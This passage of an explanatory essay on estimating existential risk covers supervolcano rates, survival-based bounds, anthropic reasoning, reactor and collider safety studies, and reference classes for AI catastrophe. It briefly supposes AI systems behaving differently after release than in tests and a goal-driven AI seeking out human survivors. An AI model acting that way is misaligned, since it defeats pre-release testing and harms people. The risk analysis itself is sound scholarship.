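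This evidence makes a near-extinction after Toba look unlikely. It is weaker evidence that a modern society would cope, because people then had no harvests or food trade to lose. A super-eruption today could cause a terrible famine and still leave billions of survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, reports that volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could cause human extinction.

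Flood basalts are a more plausible cause of extinction. These vast outpourings of lava continue for hundreds of thousands of years, and geologists link them to several mass extinctions. But flood basalts begin only once every 20 to 30 million years.

### How much of Ord's figure is data

We can separate measurement from judgement by calculating what share of eruptions would have to end in existential catastrophe to produce Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000. That share depends on which eruption rate is right.

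| Eruption size and estimate | Average interval | Chance per century | Share needed for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 8 or more, Rougier and colleagues' best estimate | 17,000 years | 1 in 170 | 1.7% |
| Magnitude 8 or more, their 95% interval | 5,200–48,000 years | 1 in 52 to 1 in 480 | 0.5–4.8% |
| Magnitude 8 or more, earlier estimate | 45,000–714,000 years | 1 in 450 to 1 in 7,100 | 4.5–71% |
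| Toba-sized, range cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh | 60,000–6 million years | 1 in 600 to 1 in 60,000 | 6% to impossible |

The last row ends in "impossible" because an eruption with a 1 in 60,000 chance of happening can't create a 1 in 10,000 risk. If Toba-sized eruptions are that rare, most of the risk would have to come from smaller super-eruptions, which are easier to survive.

The best estimate from the data is a 1 in 170 chance of a super-eruption this century. Reducing that to 1 in 10,000 takes a further factor of about 60, which is a matter of judgement. Someone who accepts the modest cooling in recent models could reasonably choose a much larger factor, which would lower the risk. Someone worried about the collapse of civilisation, which Ord's definition includes if it is permanent, might hesitate to do so. Super-eruptions are therefore a comparison hazard with a roughly known frequency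 but no measured chance of ending humanity.

### What 200,000 years of survival can show

We can put an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural hazards without knowing what any eruption or asteroid would do, because humans have lived with all of these hazards for a very long time. If the risk were high, humans would probably have died out by now.

Suppose that the risk of extinction is the same every year, and call it *r*. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − *r*, and the chance of surviving *T* years in a row is

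(1 − *r*)ᵀ ≈ exp(−*rT*)

when *r* is small. For a 95% upper bound, find the value of *r* at which survival would have had only a 5% chance:

exp(−*rT*) = 0.05

*rT* = ln 20 ≈ 3

*r* ≈ 3/*T*

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, so the 95% upper bound is 3/200,000, or about 1 in 67,000 per year and 1 in 670 per century. Any risk above this bound would have given humanity less than a 5% chance of lasting this long. That doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true risk is below the bound.

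Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the same formula with different cut-offs. One rules out any rate that would have made survival less than 10% likely. A much more cautious one rules out only rates that would have made survival less likely than one in a million.

| Record of survival | Length in years | 10% cut-off | 5% cut-off (3/*T*) | One-in-a-million cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, from fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
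| *Homo sapiens*, from fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 105,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Since the split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 196,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 670,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

All the bounds are annual, and they cover unknown natural hazards as well as familiar ones. The risk need not have been constant, because the same calculation limits its average if it varied. Applying the bounds today requires only that natural risk is no higher now than it was for our ancestors. Technology, a larger population and a wider habitat may have reduced some natural risks, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues can ignore this because a lower risk would still fall under the bound. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a caution from Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, that the bound doesn't account for how natural threats might interact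 with the fragile systems modern societies depend on.

The fossil record of other species fits these limits. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite extinction rates of up to 1.8 per million years for a typical mammal species, or about 1 in 560,000 per year. Human-like species lasted a median of 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record.

The bound also limits the share of super-eruptions that could kill everyone. If super-eruptions happen every 17,000 years and total natural risk is below 1 in 670,000 a year, that share is at most about 2.5%. With only the 200,000-year record of *Homo sapiens*, the limit rises to 25%. Ord's figure implies a share of 1.7%, which is within both limits but fairly close to the lower one. This tests only the extinction part of his estimate. People who lived a million years ago had no civilisation to lose, so their survival can't show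 how easily one would collapse.

### Whether survivors can trust the record

An obvious objection is that every living observer will find a history of survival, however dangerous the world is, because nobody would be here to do the calculation if humanity had died out. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this makes people underestimate the hazards that could have killed their ancestors.

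Their numerical example is easiest to follow with 1,000 imaginary planets. Suppose that in a million years each planet has a 50% chance of a Toba-scale eruption, and that its people have a 10% chance of surviving one. On average, 500 planets have no eruption, and people survive on 50 of the other 500. That leaves people on 550 planets, of which only 50, about 9%, have had an eruption. The true chance was 50%, about 5.5 times as high.

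The gap widens as the hazard becomes deadlier. For events certain to kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates". The objection applies most strongly to rates estimated from Earth's past. It matters much less for asteroids, because astronomers can count the ones in space today.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modeled this problem. They assumed that after humans appear, some further step, such as language or science, must happen before anyone can study the past. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the correction less than doubles their upper bounds, even if the step would normally take billions of years. This is because in a very dangerous world, the few species that become observers must do so quickly, before something kills them. They would therefore look back on a much shorter history than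 humans do.

The correction becomes large only if observers need a nearly fixed time to develop. If science always took 200,000 years to develop, anyone able to study their species' history would necessarily find that it had survived that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such fixed timing implausible. Some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

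In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that no correction is needed. Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who studies Earth's history from Mars. Jill would exist even if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so her evidence is not subject to survivorship bias. She and Jack find the same eruptions, and both find that humans survived all of them. Thomas argues that they should reach the same estimate because they have the same evidence, even though Jack could not have seen a fatal eruption.

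The factor of 5.5 is wrong for estimating risk because it assumes survivors already know the true eruption rate and want to predict how many eruptions they will find. People estimating a risk instead know how many eruptions there were and want the rate. They also have to count survival itself as evidence that the rate is low, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel.

The same numbers can be used to check this. Suppose that the record covers eleven periods of a million years and contains one eruption, which people survived. Compare a dangerous world, where the chance of an eruption is 50% per period, with a safer one where it is 1 in 11. In both worlds people have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. The chance of getting exactly this record is

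- dangerous world: 11 × (0.5 × 0.1) × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.0005
- safer world: 11 × (1/11 × 0.1) × (10/11)¹⁰ ≈ 0.039

The record is about 72 times more likely in the safer world. Survivors of the dangerous world would see too few eruptions on average, but hardly any of them would last eleven million years. Someone who started out thinking the two worlds equally likely should therefore strongly favour the rate the record shows.

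Thomas makes the same criticism of the correction by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. They took it as given that humans had survived long enough to become observers, and then asked what the length of the record added. But surviving that long is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. Including this evidence removes the correction and restores the original bound.

*A Pin and a Balloon*, a paper on runaway global warming, defends the anthropic shadow against several counterarguments. Thomas acknowledges that his reply depends on a contested choice about how people should reason when chance affects the number of observers. This unresolved dispute has little practical effect on the natural extinction bound. The bound needs no change if Thomas is right, and if he is wrong it rises by less than a factor of two, unless observers need a nearly fixed time to develop.

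### Hazards too new for the bound

Humanity's survival so far is much weaker evidence about dangers that people have created recently. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their result to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. The result still gives some information about natural hazards that modern life has made worse, such as diseases that now spread by air travel. Anyone who claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of ending humanity must also believe that modern conditions have made such diseases at least 14 times more dangerous.

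For a completely new hazard, the only relevant record is the time since it appeared. ChatGPT brought large language models to a mass audience in late 2022, about four years ago. With *T* = 4, 3/*T* gives an upper bound of 75% per year. The approximation is poor for probabilities this large, and the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%. So four years of survival can't rule out, at the 95% level, a hazard with a 53% chance of killing everyone each year. At that rate, humanity would have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of surviving the next decade.

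Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade works out to at least 1% per year if the risk is constant. Ruling out a 1% annual risk in the same way would take about 300 years of survival, and ruling out Ord's 1 in 10 per century would take about 2,800. Both periods assume a constant hazard, but surviving today's AI systems is weak evidence about more capable ones.

None of this makes the high estimates more likely to be true, since a risk of one in a billion fits four years of survival even better than a risk of 53%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use other evidence to conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. Their main example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If 0.1% of nuclear wars ended in extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their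 most cautious bound on all natural risk. However, the 0.1% is an assumption, and we can't test it against humanity's 200,000 years of survival.

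## What happened when reactors and colliders were judged this way

People have compared new technologies with natural hazards before. In the 1970s, American engineers compared the risk from nuclear reactors with the risk from meteorites. Around 2000, physicists argued that a new particle collider was safe because cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years. The collider comparison was much stronger because the natural collisions were close to the ones planned for the experiment.

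### Reactors and meteorites

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of how likely a serious reactor accident was and how many people it could kill. It wanted to use the results to advise Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over from the Atomic Energy Commission, published their work in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400.

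American reactors of the types the team studied had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without melting any fuel. By the 3/*T* rule for survival records, that could rule out only a melting rate above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year, so the team had to estimate any lower rate by calculation.

They used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and follows it forward through each safety system that might work or fail. A fault tree starts with the failure of a safety system and works backwards to the stuck valves, operator errors and maintenance mistakes that could cause it. Engineers had data on valves and pumps, so they could estimate how often a whole system would fail even if that system had never failed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen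 Hanauer, a technical adviser at the commission, found this plan persuasive but also troubling.

An example with invented numbers shows both the appeal and the danger. Suppose that a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, that either of two emergency pumps can then keep the core from melting, and that each pump fails to start 1 time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail together 1 time in 10,000, and the core melts once in 10 million years. But suppose that a tenth of pump failures are what engineers call common-cause failures, in which one event, such as a fire in shared wiring, disables both pumps. Then both fail about 1 time in 1,000, and the core is about ten times as likely to melt.

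Rasmussen's team concluded that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, or once in 200 years for the 100 reactors they expected by 1980. They thought most such accidents would kill nobody. To estimate how often one would kill many people, they considered 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population.

| Event in the United States | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
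|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane crash | 1 in 2 years | 1 in 2,000 years |
| Fire | 1 in 7 years | 1 in 200 years |
| Earthquake | 1 in 20 years | 1 in 50 years |
| Meteorite impact | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
| 100 reactors | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |

The meteorite figures were also calculated, since no meteorite was known to have killed a hundred Americans, and they still look fairly accurate. An asteroid over 140 metres hits Earth about every 20,000 years, and the United States covers about 2% of the planet, so one should hit the country about once every million years. The study's figure may be a little low, because smaller, more frequent objects could also kill 1,000 people if they struck a city.

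A bigger problem was that the table counted only people who would die soon after the accident. The team estimated that an accident with a chance of 1 in a million per reactor-year would kill fewer than ten people in that time, but would also cause about 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. That would be about 5,000 cancers if the rate held for 30 years. The team left such deaths out because it had no matching data for other kinds of accident, and it added that the extra cancers would be hard to notice among the 17,000 that the exposed population would have each year anyway. That is true, but the cancers would be just as harmful even if nobody could trace them to the reactor. Meteorites cause most of their deaths at once, so leaving out later deaths made reactors look safer by comparison.

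### The Lewis review

The team said it was not judging whether the risk was acceptable. The NRC was less careful in its press release, where it called the risk very low compared with other natural and man-made risks. After Congressman Morris Udall wrote to express misgivings about the study, particularly its executive summary, the NRC asked a panel led by physicist Harold Lewis to review it.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the fault-tree method sound. They couldn't tell whether the probabilities calculated by Rasmussen's team were too high or too low, but they were certain that the team had understated its uncertainty. The team had said its probabilities were accurate to within a factor of 5 either way. The reviewers thought that factor was too small but declined to give a better one.

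Their most damaging example concerned control rods, which operators insert into a reactor to stop the nuclear reaction. The study team needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If rods failed independently, three would fail together 1 time in a trillion. If 1% of single failures took the other rods with them, the chance was 1 in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product) and got 1 in a billion. An ordinary average gives about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times the team's figure. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". NRC staff later made an estimate for the whole shutdown system from a real case, a German reactor whose system turned out not to work during a test. Their estimate was 4 to 5 times the study's, a much smaller error than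 the rod calculation might suggest.

The reviewers also doubted that fires, earthquakes and human error added as little to the risk as the study claimed. In March 1975, seven months before the final report, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several supposedly independent safety systems at once. Operators shut the reactor down safely. Rasmussen's team then calculated that the fire had had a 1 in 300 chance of melting the core, partly by treating the moment when the last four relief valves failed as random, although they failed because their shared air supply ran out. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the same reasoning would give a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

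On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the criticism, withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, and stated that it no longer considered the study's figure for the overall risk of reactor accidents reliable (NRC 1979). It told staff not to compare that risk with other risks unless they also explained how uncertain it was. Staff could still use fault trees to compare reactor designs or to find which failures mattered most. The method is still used, and in a later history NRC officials call risk assessment one of their most powerful tools.

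### What the accident record shows

About ten weeks later, a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, cooling water escaped, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency supply. Rasmussen's team had named small leaks and human error among the main sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was giving both too little attention. The study was a good guide to what to worry about, at least in this case, but it did worse on fire. A 1982 NRC review of the most dangerous events at American reactors from 1969 to 1979, described in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, ranked Three Mile Island first and the Browns Ferry fire second.

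With rounded totals for reactor-years, it is possible to test the predicted frequency of 1 in 20,000.

| Record | Reactor-years | Core melts expected | Core melts observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States to March 1979 | about 400 | 0.02 | 1 |
| United States to 2026 | about 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Worldwide to 2026 | about 20,000 | 1 | 4, in two accidents |

The top row makes the study's prediction look much worse than it should, because the period it covers ends just after an accident, which exaggerates the rate. Over the whole American record, the predicted rate gives a 22% chance of at least one melted core, so one accident is not very surprising.

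The worldwide row is a looser test because its reactor-years include designs that the team never studied. The four melted cores were at Three Mile Island and in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, all water-cooled like the ones in the study. (Chernobyl's reactor was of a very different type.) If the four meltdowns were independent, the chance of seeing at least four when expecting one would be about 2%. But a single tsunami caused the three in Japan by knocking out the reactors' power in 2011. Counting two accidents instead of four cores raises the chance to 26%. Even counting every core gives a rate of 1 in 5,000, which is four times the prediction and within the factor of 5 that the reviewers thought too narrow.

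Some people at the time thought the study had erred in the other direction. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average results were most likely 12 times too high. If that were true of core melts, the chance of one in the whole American record would have been only about 2%.

The predictions of deaths need a separate check, because a core melt can kill many people or none. Radiation killed nobody in the short term at Three Mile Island or Fukushima, which fits the team's view that most core melts would cause no early deaths. Estimates of early deaths from severe releases have also fallen. Atomic Insights' *State of the art analysis of the potential consequences* quotes NRC figures from 1982 of 92 early deaths at the Peach Bottom plant and 45 at Surry, the two plants that Rasmussen's team had studied in detail. A more recent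 NRC study calculated far fewer. But the team may have underestimated cancers, since Lewis and colleagues thought scientific opinion allowed for 5 or even 10 times as many as the team had estimated.

The team may therefore have underestimated core melts and cancers and overestimated early deaths. Errors like these can partly cancel out, so a correct total wouldn't show that the reasoning was right.

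No one has been able to check the meteorite comparison itself either. About 50 years have passed without a reactor accident that quickly killed 1,000 Americans. By the 3/*T* rule, that record rules out only rates above 6% per year, 60,000 times the study's estimate of 1 in a million. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right even though nobody could measure whether they were.

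### Colliders and cosmic rays

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, near New York, smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Before it opened in 2000, some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could keep attracting and absorbing nuclei until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this impossible, but many wanted reassurance that would hold even if the theory was wrong.

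Cosmic rays provided evidence about the danger from colliders. They include heavy nuclei that hit other matter in space, often with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions made killer strangelets, one should have consumed the Moon long ago. Because the Moon had survived 4.5 billion years of these collisions, the physicists didn't have to list everything that could go wrong and multiply the chances, as the reactor engineers did.

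Cosmic-ray collisions don't perfectly match those in a collider. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain in *Probing the Improbable* that debris from a cosmic ray hitting stationary matter flies off at high speed, while two beams that meet head-on in a collider can leave slow-moving debris. Slow strangelets would be more likely to react with ordinary matter. Arnon Dar and two colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Strangelets from those collisions would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields, end up inside new stars and destroy them. From the observed rate of exploding stars, Dar's group calculated that the chance of disaster over RHIC's planned ten years was below 1 in 50 million.

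A second group, led by Wit Busza, based its argument on the Moon's survival. On cautious assumptions, their first paper gave limits on the risk as weak as 1 in 10,000, which they described as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The physicist Adrian Kent explained the flaw in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003). On the group's most cautious assumptions, if a collider were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 killer strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon could not have survived. But if the collider's chance of disaster is 10,000 times smaller, so is the expected number of strangelets on the Moon. If that expected number is *n*, the Moon's chance of survival is exp(−*n*).

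| Chance that the collider destroys the Earth | Expected killer strangelets on the Moon | Chance that the Moon survives |
|---|---|---|
| Close to certain | 10,000 | effectively zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 3,300 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

The Moon's survival is overwhelming evidence against near-certain disaster, but it barely counts against a 1 in 10,000 chance. After Kent's criticism, Busza's group removed the reassuring remarks. Improved calculations also lowered each of the group's limits tenfold, but the limit in the most cautious case was still 1 in 100,000. Kent stressed that all these figures are upper limits and that the true risk may well be zero, but he objected to treating the limits alone as proof of safety.

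To show that even Dar's limit was not negligible, Kent multiplied it by the world's population, then about six billion, and got 120 expected deaths. A member of the panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called this multiplication "absurd". Kent replied that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a gamble with the same expected toll is at least as bad.

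Some people at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed an "asteroid test", under which a new extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids, taken as about 1 in a billion per year. Kent saw no reason why an existing danger should justify adding another that people could easily avoid. He instead scaled up British safety rules for radioactive waste to the world's population and got a limit below 1 in a million billion per year. The two standards were a million times apart, so the choice of comparison hazard can largely determine whether a new risk is judged acceptable.

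The cosmic-ray argument also faced the problem of survivorship, since nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) dealt with most cases by pointing out that no planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole or a lump of strange matter. But this doesn't help with vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Nobody could see it before it reached them.

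Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom used the Earth's age to estimate the risk of a collider disaster. The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late for a habitable planet. They reasoned that if catastrophes often wiped out whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that had formed earlier. They concluded that such events happen less than once per billion years in any one place. Because natural collisions would trigger a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would, they put the annual risk from colliders below 1 in a trillion.

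In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent objected to both steps. If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate, a planet that forms late is as likely to last long enough for observers to evolve as one that forms early, so its formation date gives no information about the rate. Tegmark and Bostrom's argument works only if a catastrophe can ruin a region before its planets form. That is implausible for strangelets, black holes or asteroids, but much more plausible for vacuum decay, the case for which they most need the argument, so this objection doesn't defeat their whole argument. Kent's objection to the last step is harder to answer. On cautious assumptions, the factor of 1,000 between natural collisions and colliders falls to 10, which weakens the limit to 1 in 10 billion per year.

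By 2008 people were worrying about the microscopic black holes that CERN's Large Hadron Collider might create. Ord and colleagues praise the safety analysis by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano because it doesn't depend on a single argument. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, those made by the collider could be dangerous, and those made by cosmic rays harmless, only if they quickly lost their electric charge. Current physics suggests that a black hole unable to evaporate couldn't lose its charge either. Even if both arguments failed, a black hole might take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway. If it would work faster, cosmic rays would also have created black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, yet astronomers see very old stars of both kinds.

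### When the argument itself may be wrong

Layers like these matter because every safety argument might contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues express this with a formula:

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

Here *X* is the disaster, *A* means that the argument is sound, and *P*(*X* | *A*) is the probability of disaster if it is. A safety report gives only *P*(*X* | *A*). The second half of the formula is the risk from model error, and no report can include a full calculation of this risk for its own argument.

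Suppose we treat Dar's limit for RHIC, 2 in a billion per year, as an estimate. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument behind it. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%. Suppose also that if the argument is wrong, the chance of disaster is only 1 in a million per year. Apart from Dar's limit, these inputs are illustrative.

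- if the argument is sound: 0.000000002 × 0.997 ≈ 2 in a billion
- if it is flawed: 0.000001 × 0.003 = 3 in a billion
- total: about 5 in a billion

Even with that very low guess, more than half of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the chance of disaster given a flawed argument were 1 in 1,000, the total would be about 3 in a million, or 1,500 times Dar's figure. The possibility of a mistake accounts for most of the risk whenever the reported probability is smaller than the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster if there is one, and lowering the reported probability further then barely changes the total.

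A 0.3% chance of error is not an especially pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954, American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

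The weak point of the formula is *P*(*X* | not *A*), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is wrong. A mistake in the argument removes one reason for confidence, but it doesn't make disaster likely, and there may be other reasons for confidence. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to use for the Large Hadron Collider. The formula is therefore a good reason to distrust a reported risk of 1 in a billion, but we can't use it to calculate the right figure.

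The same calculation works for AI. Suppose a company argues that its new system is safe to release and puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a million. Suppose also that 10% of such arguments have a serious flaw, and that the chance of a catastrophe is 1% if the company's argument has one. All three numbers are illustrative.

- if the argument is sound: 0.000001 × 0.9 ≈ 1 in 1.1 million
- if it is flawed: 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000
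- total: about 1 in 1,000

Almost all the risk comes from the possible flaw in the argument, so the company would gain little by refining its 1 in a million estimate. A second, independent argument with the same 10% chance of a flaw would help much more. Both would be flawed only 1% of the time, and if the chance of catastrophe were still 1% in that case, the total risk would drop to about 1 in 10,000. But if both arguments assume that the system behaves the same way after release as it does in tests, and that assumption is false, both are flawed. This is a common-cause failure like those in reactors, and multiplying the two 10% figures would be the same mistake as treating two pumps on shared wiring as independent.

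The formula also applies to alarming arguments. Suppose an argument implies a 90% chance of catastrophe, has an even chance of being sound, and the risk is 1% if it isn't. The total risk is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 46%. Doubt about the argument roughly halves the estimate here, whereas in the company's case it raised the estimate a thousandfold.

### How far a natural frequency transfers

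The frequency of a natural event can stand in for the frequency of a man-made disaster only to the extent that the two share a causal process. Cosmic-ray collisions and collider collisions share nearly all of theirs. Physicists needed further arguments to cover the differences, such as the speed of the debris, and much of Kent's criticism applies there. Meteorite strikes and reactor accidents have no causal process in common, so better data on meteorites could never have corrected an error about control rods. The comparison could only convey the size of a reactor risk that had been estimated by other means.

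AI is like the reactors in this respect. Tegmark and Bostrom say their limits don't generally cover disasters that become possible only once people have developed a certain technology, such as engineered microorganisms. Colliders were an exception because the same collisions happen in nature. AI systems don't occur naturally, so the frequency of asteroid impacts is not evidence about how often they would cause disasters.

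Lewis and colleagues made a similar distinction when they discussed whether the Browns Ferry fire was a near miss. It is fair to call a meteorite landing a hundred yards away a near miss, because it could just as easily have landed closer. Hundreds of cars pass within five feet of a driver every day on a two-way street, but these are not near misses, because other drivers are steering them. Some do cross the centre line, but finding out how often requires studying the drivers.

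## Choosing a reference class for AI

We can't use asteroid rates to estimate the frequency of AI disasters, but some other kind of past event might be similar enough to learn from. People have suggested several, including the extinctions that followed the spread of humans and the record of earlier dangerous inventions. The resulting probabilities differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

### One event, many base rates

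Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 50-year-old man will die within ten years. He smokes, and he also runs marathons. With invented figures, the chance might be 4% for men of his age, 9% for smokers of his age and 2% for marathon runners. All three base rates are correct, and he belongs to all three classes. The insurer could look for smokers who run marathons, but there are few of them, and adding more details eventually leaves only the man himself, with no past deaths from which to estimate a rate.

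The reference class problem is that a case belongs to many classes, and its probability can depend on which one is used. The problem is easy to see on the frequency view of probability, because every frequency is measured within some class. Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief face it as well, since they still have to decide which evidence to base their beliefs on. He suggests treating conditional probabilities as basic. The chance of death for a 50-year-old smoker then has a definite value, but "this man's chance of death" has none until someone specifies which facts about him to use. This clarifies what the probabilities mean, but an insurer would still have to choose which facts to use.

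*Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) agrees that calling a probability a degree of belief doesn't help, because it leaves open which objective facts should constrain that belief. So someone who defends a 10% chance of extinction as "only my degree of belief" still has to explain what the 10% is based on.

Because insurers have many customers, they can try different groupings and keep the ones that predict deaths best. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem in this way when someone makes many predictions at once, although they can't solve it for any one individual. Human extinction is an individual case, and there are no previous human extinctions to test the groupings against.

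### The main candidates

The economist Zachary Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for the risk from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people in every area. He knew of no earlier attempt to do this. His main table covers the first fifty years after such a system appears.

| Reference class | What it counts | Lowest to highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
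|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | Estimated chance of extinction from asteroids, bioweapons, nuclear war and others | 0 to 0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |
| Newly capable species | Share of other species that died out after one arrived | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Threatening inventions | Extinctions caused by past inventions that could have seemed threatening (none so far) | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
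| AI systems to date | Deaths in reported AI incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0 to 0.104% | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
| Product defects | Recalls of, and deaths from, cars, drugs and meat | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, while the geometric mean in effect averages orders of magnitude. Freitas-Groff gives less weight to near-duplicate entries within each class.

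Freitas-Groff gives two reasons for using **known extinction threats** as a reference class. First, AI is one of many things that people have argued could wipe out humanity, so the others offer a benchmark. Second, extinction from any cause requires almost everyone to die at around the same time, so if that is hard in general, it should be hard for AI to cause too. The second reason is more convincing, because human resilience matters whatever the threat is. However, an AI system pursuing a goal might deliberately seek out survivors, unlike an asteroid, so Freitas-Groff expects the figures from this class to be too low for AI.

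He included only threats with some empirical basis for an estimate. That rule keeps out guesses, but it also means that every threat in the class has an empirical basis that AI risk lacks. He left out Ord's supervolcano estimate because he couldn't see how to get from the frequency of eruptions to a chance of extinction.

Asteroids contribute little to the 0.00539%. Three of the sixteen annual estimates in the class are for asteroids. If all sixteen had equal weight, two estimates for biological attacks would supply about three-quarters of the total. Those two come from fitting a curve to past attacks and extending it to eight billion deaths, so 0.00539% is mostly a guess about bioweapons, even when it is quoted as the risk from asteroid-like hazards.

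One of the asteroid entries also appears to be a mistake. Freitas-Groff gives the yearly chance of an impact by an object over 10 km as 0.000000667, or 1 in 1.5 million, but that is Ord's figure for a century. Correcting it would lower the arithmetic mean by only about 4% at equal weights, so the asteroids again have little effect on the mean.

One possible reference class for AI is species displaced by more capable ones. About half of all species of large land animals died out between 40,000 and 4,000 years ago, after humans arrived. The common comparison between humans facing AI and gorillas facing humans draws on this class, which includes cases where a competitor uses resources without regard to its neighbours. Freitas-Groff adds that if intelligent agents tend to seek resources and self-preservation, as many arguments about AI assume, intelligent animals should do so too.

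The figure depends on which animals count as newly capable. With humans alone, it is 50%. Freitas-Groff also averages over the eight living species of great ape, which gives 6.25% because, as far as he knows, none of the other seven has driven a species extinct. Averaging over 450 primate species gives 0.11%. He cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Greater intelligence alone evidently doesn't give a species that control, and humans are the only members of the class that clearly had whatever else is needed.

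The timing is a guess as well. Those extinctions took thousands of years, and Freitas-Groff needed a figure for fifty. He gave some weight to AI moving at the speed of a biological species, which makes the human-based entries zero. He also gave some weight to AI doing as much computation within fifty years as in all of human history, which leaves those entries unchanged. The class also misses the obvious difference that people design AI, whereas mammoths didn't design the humans who hunted them. People can test an AI system and decline to build it.

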